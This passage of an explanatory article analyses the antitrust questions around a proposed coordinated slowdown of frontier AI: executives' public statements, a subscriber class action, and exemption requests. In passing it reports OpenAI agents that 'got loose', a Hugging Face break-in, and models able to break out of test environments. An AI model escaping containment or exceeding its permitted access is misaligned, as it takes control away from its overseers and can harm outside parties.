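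Some of the people who signed this letter, usually called an employee letter, were running the companies. Fortune lists Amodei and several of Anthropic's other founders among the signatories, along with the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Senior people at rival labs had thus already made a joint request to the government, though none of them had promised the others anything about their own models.

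Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and two days later Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, publicly opposed slowing down. People in the industry were therefore already arguing about the idea when Amodei published his essay soon afterwards.

### What each company undertook

Amodei's essay makes several proposals and one commitment, which is to give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access to Anthropic. Amodei wrote that the company was making this commitment "unilaterally". According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, the evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove material for reasons such as security or commercial confidentiality, and the evaluators could say publicly when a removal mattered.

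Amodei proposed the slowdown in his second step, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress". Parekh explains that Amodei preferred checkpoints to limits on computing power because he thought companies could get round limits on computing power more easily. For example, a company would need certified evidence of a model's alignment before releasing it if the model could break out of ordinary test environments. Anthropic did not bind itself to this step on 12 September.

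| Speaker | Public position | What his company undertook |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Labs should slow the growth of capabilities, with common limits and government support. | To admit outside evaluators, whatever its rivals did |
| Altman, OpenAI | He agreed on the need to "pace the frontier" and welcomed a federal framework. | To admit evaluators too |
| Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right." He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but companies could hold back new capabilities from the public. | Nothing |
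| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | He agreed with Amodei's proposals. | Nothing that press reports describe |

*Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) is the source for the wording of Altman's and Musk's replies, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* is the source for Musk's later remark. In a separate article, Outlook India judged that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) likewise said that the three rivals had endorsed "variations" of it.

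Two of the four companies publicly promised to let evaluators in, but none publicly promised to slow down. In June, Anthropic had said that a credible pause would have to specify "what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates". None of the replies on 12 September specified any of these.

OpenAI's promise about evaluators was still a response to Anthropic's. Altman wrote "we will do the same", and he would probably not have announced it that day if Amodei had stayed silent. But neither company made its promise conditional on the other's. In his November essay, Amodei describes how this kind of matching can happen without an agreement. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. A lab that lost researchers to Anthropic over safety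 would have its own reason to copy its promise about evaluators, which makes this look more like conscious parallelism than coordination.

That would change if OpenAI dropped its evaluators and Anthropic complained that OpenAI had broken an agreement between the two companies, not just a promise to the public.

### The subscribers' case

Paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent a nationwide class of such subscribers. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), an Associated Press report, they allege that the companies agreed, largely on 12 September, to coordinate a slowdown, and that subscribers will get less for their money because AI will improve more slowly than it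 would under competition.

The plaintiffs also allege that the coordination began to form months earlier. According to Shorouk News' *دعوى قضائية*, an Arabic-language report, their evidence includes the July letter and its line about the pressure not to slow down alone. The line shows that the signatories understood why a lab would want its rivals to slow down too, but it is weak evidence of a private deal because they were asking the government to solve the problem. Meta's chief scientist also signed the letter, but the plaintiffs did not sue Meta.

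Musk's remark about holding back releases helps the plaintiffs more than calls to slow research do, because subscribers lose nothing when research slows but lose something if companies finish better models and keep them from the public. The remark would be far more damaging if Musk had privately proposed this to Altman.

None of the companies had commented when the Associated Press reported the case a day after the filing. SpaceXAI later tried to separate itself from the other defendants by invoking arbitration, a private alternative to court. On 27 October, the plaintiffs urged the judge not to allow this (Koenig, 2026). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused SpaceXAI's request. The ruling is procedural and has no bearing on whether the companies agreed to anything.

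The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between profit-making companies controlled its safety. He objects to who would be in charge of the slowdown. The plaintiffs don't accuse the companies of inventing the danger, and Rowley himself repeats the warning that other critics regard as a sales pitch.

### Agreement or a shared reaction?

Unlike the plaintiffs in *Twombly*, who could not say who had agreed to what, or when, these plaintiffs can name four executives and a date, and can quote some of what the executives said. They have more trouble specifying what the four agreed to do.

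Their best argument is that a public invitation followed by public acceptance amounts to an agreement. The Supreme Court's 1939 ruling on the film distributors supports them, since Amodei proposed concerted action and his rivals knew about it. But the distributors also took part, so the comparison holds only if the labs then slowed down together. So far their conduct is mixed. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but the model's poor results in safety tests were reason enough to do so.

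The plus factor that counts most in antitrust cases is conduct that would hurt a company unless its rivals did the same. Slowing down seems at first to fit this description closely. The July signatories wrote that no company could easily slow down alone, and Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That phrase is very useful to critics, because a cartel also lets its members do together what would ruin them if they acted alone.

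But people who sincerely fear the technology would face the same problem. Felstead cites an earlier paper by Amanda Askell, who has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and others. It describes the race between labs as a "collective action problem", in which everybody would be better off cooperating but each company thinks it should defect. A price cartel and an arms treaty both solve problems of this kind. The problem gives the labs a reason to want an agreement, but it doesn't show that they made one, or whether they wanted it for money or safety.

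The labs have also had more than the usual opportunities to confer. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic carried out what Lawfare calls a "first-of-its-kind" joint evaluation, limited to models already released to the public. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would organise talks with other companies about coordination. Such talks come close to the stronger version of the factor, in which companies create an occasion for regular communication. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger than it looks from the public statements if Anthropic discussed limits on releases with OpenAI in those talks, but the talks would help them much less if Anthropic discussed only how to verify a pause that governments might one day order.

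Simultaneous replies are poor evidence of coordination here. The Supreme Court's hypothetical in *Twombly* was about rivals who change course at the same moment for no visible reason, but here there was a visible reason, a long essay that everybody was reading. Altman did not change course on 12 September, since he had talked about pacing in July, after OpenAI's agents had got loose, and he said in his reply that the company had been discussing it for weeks. Musk had signed the call for a pause in 2023. Amodei changed his position the most. He writes that a slowdown "made little sense" in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from the delay.

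All four had seen the same events that summer, and Amodei wrote that every lab should behave as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it. Parekh adds a commercial motive. He recalls that in June the government took Anthropic's best models off the market for about three weeks and then restricted OpenAI's. A company that loses three weeks of sales to a sudden government order has reason to prefer predictable rules that also apply to its competitors, and two companies could reach that view separately.

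A shared reaction therefore explains most of the public record. It explains the proposal for evaluators less well, because the break-in did not point to that remedy, but Altman could have taken the idea from Amodei's text, which he had read. The record would also look the same if the executives had spoken by phone in August and then staged the exchange. That account assumes a call for which there is no public evidence, and it has to explain why Amodei would draw attention to the antitrust problem in his essay. One possible explanation is that a company with something to hide would have the most reason to want an antitrust exemption.

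### Could the labs lawfully agree to slow down?

Felstead, a researcher on antitrust and AI, wrote about this in June, before the essay and the suit. Courts judge most agreements between competitors by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds *per se*, meaning without considering any justification. Agreements to limit output are among the clearest examples. A joint pause looks like an agreement to limit output, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

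He thinks the antitrust risk depends on how a pause is arranged. A lab that pauses by itself runs little risk under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, because it has agreed with nobody, while a formal pact between labs risks *per se* condemnation. He places a third scheme between these two, in which each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests the models and orders pauses. That scheme is easier to defend than a pact, but one company's failed test could still hold up another company's product.

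This makes the choice of evaluators important. Amodei named METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and had investigated OpenAI's break-in, as an example of a suitable evaluator. If METR had desks inside several labs, it could pass information between them, though checking each lab's safety practices would not be enough to create the scheme Felstead describes. The American Conservative questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, and that Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. An evaluator that depends on a company for that much money may be reluctant to embarrass it, but this conflict of interest involves only one company, so it isn't evidence of a deal between several.

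Courts might not accept safety as a defence either. A society of engineers once argued that competitive bidding would endanger the public by lowering the quality of engineering, and the Supreme Court called the argument a "frontal assault" on the Sherman Act. Felstead sees some merit in the reply that AI is different because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had bought nothing from the labs. But he expects a company's lawyers to worry more about years of litigation and triple damages than about whether the company might eventually win.

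If the labs had made a detailed pact, with triggers, inspections and penalties, it would probably have been illegal, and the plaintiffs could have used its terms to prove it. The executives took much less legal risk with what they published on 12 September because it was so vague.

### The exemption and the charge of "moat-digging"

Amodei wanted permission before the labs went further. According to Fortune, he asked the government to mediate between them "or at least enable" their discussions by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman disagreed that they needed to wait, writing that OpenAI did not need "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to start working to give people confidence in its safety.

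The plaintiffs could argue that Altman's sentence meant he would go ahead without legal protection, but it more naturally refers to checks that OpenAI can carry out by itself, such as admitting evaluators. Either way, he and Amodei publicly disagreed about something that partners in a secret agreement would have had good reason to settle beforehand.

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies later asked both Congress and federal regulators for a "broad exemption" that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. If that description is accurate, the companies asked for much more than the waiver for conversations that Amodei had proposed in public, because the exemption would let the labs impose limits on one another as well as discuss them.

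The administration's phrase echoes Mostaque's 2023 complaint that licences would be a moat around the big labs. The charge is stronger this time because an exemption would let the leading companies decide how fast to compete, whereas a licensing law would at least leave the decisions to the government. A slowdown would also save them money on training while they kept their lead. But Grech reports that Trump had already called the premise of Amodei's essay a "sick conspiracy", so his officials were unlikely to welcome any request based on it.

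Critics of monopoly reached a similar conclusion. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse", but they also propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime, so they don't object to every conversation between the labs.

Felstead is more sympathetic. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), warned that fear of antitrust law could deter cooperation that would benefit the public. But he also opposes a general exemption. He wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which had already opened a public inquiry into collaboration between competitors, to say when they would judge a pause by the rule of reason. He thinks it would be best for Congress to require labs to stop at certain thresholds, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

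Lawyers who advise businesses have started to give practical advice on safety pacts. In November, *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) offered the labs guidance, which suggests that at least some of these pacts could be defended under antitrust law.

By the end of that month Amodei had changed his emphasis. In September his second step was for companies to coordinate, with government support where the law required it. In his November summary of the same plan, "democratic governments and industry work together" on the pace of AI. He also describes Anthropic's new measures as "voluntary and unilateral", and a company must act unilaterally to stay outside Section 1. His lawyers may have suggested the word "unilateral", but it may also be accurate.

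### Why the case may not settle the question

The plaintiffs allege an agreement to slow down products, while the critics allege one to spread a message. A company could join either without joining the other. Even if labs agreed to slow down in September 2026, each might have been warning about extinction independently for years. Labs could also have agreed on a frightening message in 2023 without needing to slow anything down.

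Even a complete victory for the plaintiffs would be hard to interpret. It would prove that these companies were willing to make secret or informal agreements, which should make an earlier agreement about publicity somewhat more believable. But it would also suggest that they had made some sacrifice to act on their warnings, unless the judge or jury found that safety was only an excuse for reducing competition. A defeat would be even less informative if it came before the companies handed over their documents.

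Much of the alleged campaign would also fall outside antitrust law. The rule that protected the railroads in *Noerr* is now called the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, after that case and *Pennington*, decided in 1965. In *Pennington*, large coal companies and a miners' union had jointly lobbied the Secretary of Labor for a minimum wage that smaller companies would struggle to pay. The Supreme Court held that this lobbying did not break antitrust law either. Labs that lobbied Congress together would probably have the same protection.

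The protection covers competitors who jointly ask the government for something, but not those who jointly withhold their work to get it. In 1990 the Court ruled on that basis against a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take on poor defendants until the city raised their fees. By the same reasoning, the labs may jointly ask Congress for a speed limit, but they may not jointly hold back their models until Congress passes one.

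The plaintiffs seem to have drafted their case with this in mind. They say they don't object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, or even for an antitrust exemption. They can therefore use the July letter as evidence of what the signatories were thinking, but not as an offence in itself. The suit also largely leaves out the conduct most critics complain about, which is using fear to win favourable rules.

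### What internal documents could still show

If the case reaches discovery, the most useful records would be those from the weeks before 12 September. The plaintiffs would want to know whether Amodei sent his essay to Altman, Musk or Hassabis before he published it, and what they wrote back. Sharing a draft would prove little by itself, because people in this circle have commented on one another's writing since at least 2015. A reply in which Altman promised to endorse the essay if Amodei included a certain sentence would be much stronger evidence, as would an OpenAI announcement about evaluators written before the essay came out.

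Notes from the talks Anthropic promised in June would matter too, especially any that record what each lab would do if the others slowed down. Internal memos could support the defence just as well. If they show OpenAI's staff arguing about pacing in early August without mentioning any contact with Anthropic, a shared reaction to the break-in would look much more likely.

Discovery may not cover the period that matters most to critics of the extinction warnings. According to press accounts, the plaintiffs say the coordination goes back months, not years, so a judge could reasonably refuse to let them search the executives' messages from May 2023. Companies often ask courts to keep the documents they hand over confidential, and a settlement could end the case before the public sees them.

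A consumer-protection investigation would seek different documents from the antitrust suit. The Federal Trade Commission enforces the law against deceptive marketing as well as antitrust law, and it can demand internal documents without a private plaintiff. If it obtained a lab's advertising plans, they could show whether the publicity staff had treated danger as a selling point and whether they had thought the claims exaggerated. Such plans would be the best test yet of the single-firm accusations that Thickstun and Sacks make against OpenAI and Anthropic. They would be evidence of a joint campaign only if one company's plan gave another company a role.
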